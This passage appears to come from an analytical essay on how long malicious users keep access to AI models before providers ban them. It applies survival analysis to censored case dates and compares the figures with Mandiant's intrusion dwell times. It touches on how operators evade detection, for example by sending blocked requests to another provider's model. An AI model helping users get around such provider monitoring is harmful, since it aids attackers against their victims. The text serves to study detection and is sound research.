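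A provider may also watch an account for some time before banning it, which lengthens the time in use. That time belongs in the figure because the operator still had access, but a reader may wrongly attribute it all to slow detection. The 53 days for Storm-2139, for example, were probably almost all response time.

Some of these effects make cases look longer and others make them look shorter, and there are no figures for the size of any of them. The minimum of about 30 days therefore applies to the ten hacking cases and can't be generalized to all hackers who use AI.

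### What survival analysis could do with the bounds

Statisticians often work with durations they know only in part. A medical study may end while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients lived for at least, say, five years. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using such incomplete cases without guessing the missing part.

It works with a curve, S(t), which gives the share of operations that still have access after t days. The curve starts at 1 and falls as bans come in. Each case adds what is known about it:

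- The ShinyHunters case, with a lower bound of 21 days, contributes S(21), the probability that an operation lasts longer than 21 days.
- The drone case, with only an upper bound, contributes 1 − S(108).
- The Mexican case, which has both, contributes S(32) − S(66), the probability that the ban falls between the two.

The analyst then looks for the curve that makes all the contributions, multiplied together, as large as possible.

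An invented example shows why survival analysis is better than a simple average. A provider bans three operators after 10, 20 and 30 days. A fourth had access for at least 60 days, and nobody knows when it ended. The average is 20 days if the fourth operator is left out, and 30 if the 60 days are treated as a complete duration. If the risk of a ban is the same on every day of use, survival analysis divides the total days of known use by the number of known bans, which gives 120 ÷ 3 = 40 days. This estimate is higher because it includes the fourth operator's 60 days without assuming that access ended then.

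Fitting a curve to the 17 cases in the table would not give a reliable estimate, in days, of typical time in use. Thirteen of the cases have no upper bound, so the curve's estimates for long durations would depend almost entirely on the shape the analyst chose. The method also assumes that the reason for a missing end date has nothing to do with how long the operation lasted. If companies are more likely to leave out dates when they were slow to ban users, that assumption fails and the curve will underestimate how long operations lasted.

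Undetected operations are a harder problem because they don't appear in the published data. Two providers could each report 60 bans, all within 30 days of the first prompt, even if one had caught all of its 60 malicious operators and the other had caught only 60 of 100. Their published data and survival curves would be identical, although 40 of the second provider's operators would still have access. Statisticians can adjust for missing cases when they know the rule by which cases go missing, for example that a study includes only people who fell ill before a certain date. Nobody knows that rule for undetected operators. An estimate would need other evidence, such as a test in which trained staff pose as attackers and the company counts how many of them its detectors miss.

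### How this compares with dwell time

Security firms have for years measured something similar called dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a victim's network before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's latest median is 14 days, for investigations it carried out in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median had fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to an article on Fixed Intel.

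Dwell time runs from a break-in to its detection, while time in use runs from the first prompt to the ban and may include weeks of writing tools before any break-in. The gap between the 14 days of dwell time and the minimum of 30 days in use for hackers who used AI models therefore doesn't show that AI companies are slower than network owners to catch attackers. Detection lag would be a closer match to dwell time, but AI companies hardly ever publish it.

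Dwell time is also measured per intrusion, while time in use is measured per account. Suppose an attacker starts using Claude on 1 March, breaks into five companies that each notice after 12 days, and loses the account on 30 April. The median dwell time is 12 days, and the time in use is 60 days. Dwell time can be the longer of the two, since an intruder might ask a chatbot for one script, never open it again, and stay in the victim's network for a year.

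Some network intruders also reveal themselves to their victims. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, and in ransomware cases the share was 44 per cent. A ransom note ends the dwell time on the day it arrives, however weak the victim's security. People who misuse AI models don't notify the provider, so one of the factors that keeps dwell times low in network intrusions is absent in these cases.

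Mandiant's cases are a selection too, since they come from organisations that found out about an intrusion and called in investigators. But Mandiant can calculate a median because it has start and end dates for many cases and counts them all the same way, while nobody outside the AI companies can calculate one for banned accounts.

A single median can also obscure large differences between groups. Criminals who want a ransom have reason to move fast, while spies have reason to stay hidden. In 2025 the median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, almost nine times the overall median. If AI misuse splits in the same way, one typical time in use for all malicious users would describe hardly any of them. The nine-month Vietnamese campaign and the hacktivist's month-long one would fit such a split, but two cases are weak evidence.

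The figure for North Korean IT workers is the most useful comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both banned such workers without saying how long they had been using the models. If these workers typically stay inside a company for around four months before being discovered, and rely on a chatbot to do the job, some of them may well have used one for months. This is an inference from other people's cases, and a worker could have spread those months over several accounts or providers.

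### Has detection become faster since 2024?

There are reasons to expect that it has. Anthropic describes new classifiers or detections after many of its cases, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some prohibited hacking requests as they come in. But blocking a request doesn't ban the user. The chikungunya platform sent blocked requests to another company's model, and its users kept access to Claude for everything else.

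Showing that detection has become faster would require detection lags for cases from different years, but the lag is known with any confidence for only two cases in the table. It was zero for the North Korean accounts in October 2024 and at least 32 days for the attack in Mexico, if Gambit's message was Anthropic's first signal. The longer lag doesn't establish that Anthropic became slower, because the North Korean hackers' servers were already known, while nobody had been looking for the attacker in the second case.

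A few more pairs of cases can be ranked by total time in use. One case certainly lasted longer than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. By this test, the campaign against Vietnam, which began by November 2024, lasted longer than either the Mexican attack or the drone project, both of which came later. This fits the idea that detection got faster, but the North Korean accounts, which were older than all three, don't fit it. Most of the other pairs can't be ranked.

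Response times are slightly better documented. OpenAI closed the Storm-2035 accounts within 11 days of Microsoft's report in August 2024, and Anthropic took roughly 10 days to deal with GTG-1002 in September 2025. In 2026 Anthropic took at most 24 days in the Mexican case and at most 30 for the chikungunya platform. All of these are upper limits, so the higher figures for 2026 don't show that responses slowed. Microsoft's response to Storm-2139 in 2024 took longer than any of these, but that case involved stolen keys belonging to many customers.

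Even when the dates are reliable, the comparison is biased toward short cases, because a report can only include operations caught before it was published. The drone team's upper bound of 108 days, for example, comes only from the end of the period that Anthropic's report covers. A similar project that started in mid-May 2026 and went unnoticed for 270 days would run until February 2027, too late for any report so far. Recent operations will therefore look short until the longer ones are detected and reported. The earliest reports are also limited because ChatGPT was too new in February 2024 for anyone to have misused it for two years.

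A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in how quickly misuse is detected. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it observed in 2025, twice the share of the year before. That shift alone could have raised the median, even if victims noticed each kind of intrusion as quickly as in 2024. The mix of cases in Anthropic's reports has changed far more. Its September 2026 report has whole sections on weapons, biology and surveillance, where the work can take months and each request may look harmless.

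Better detection could even raise the average time in use among published cases. Suppose a provider faces 100 operations in 2024, stops 20 immediately, and takes 40 days to stop each of the other 80. In 2026 it again faces 100 and stops 60 immediately, but the remaining 40 are the most careful and take 60 days each. The average across all 100 falls from 32 days to 24. If the provider reports only the operations it didn't stop immediately, the published average rises from 40 days to 60.
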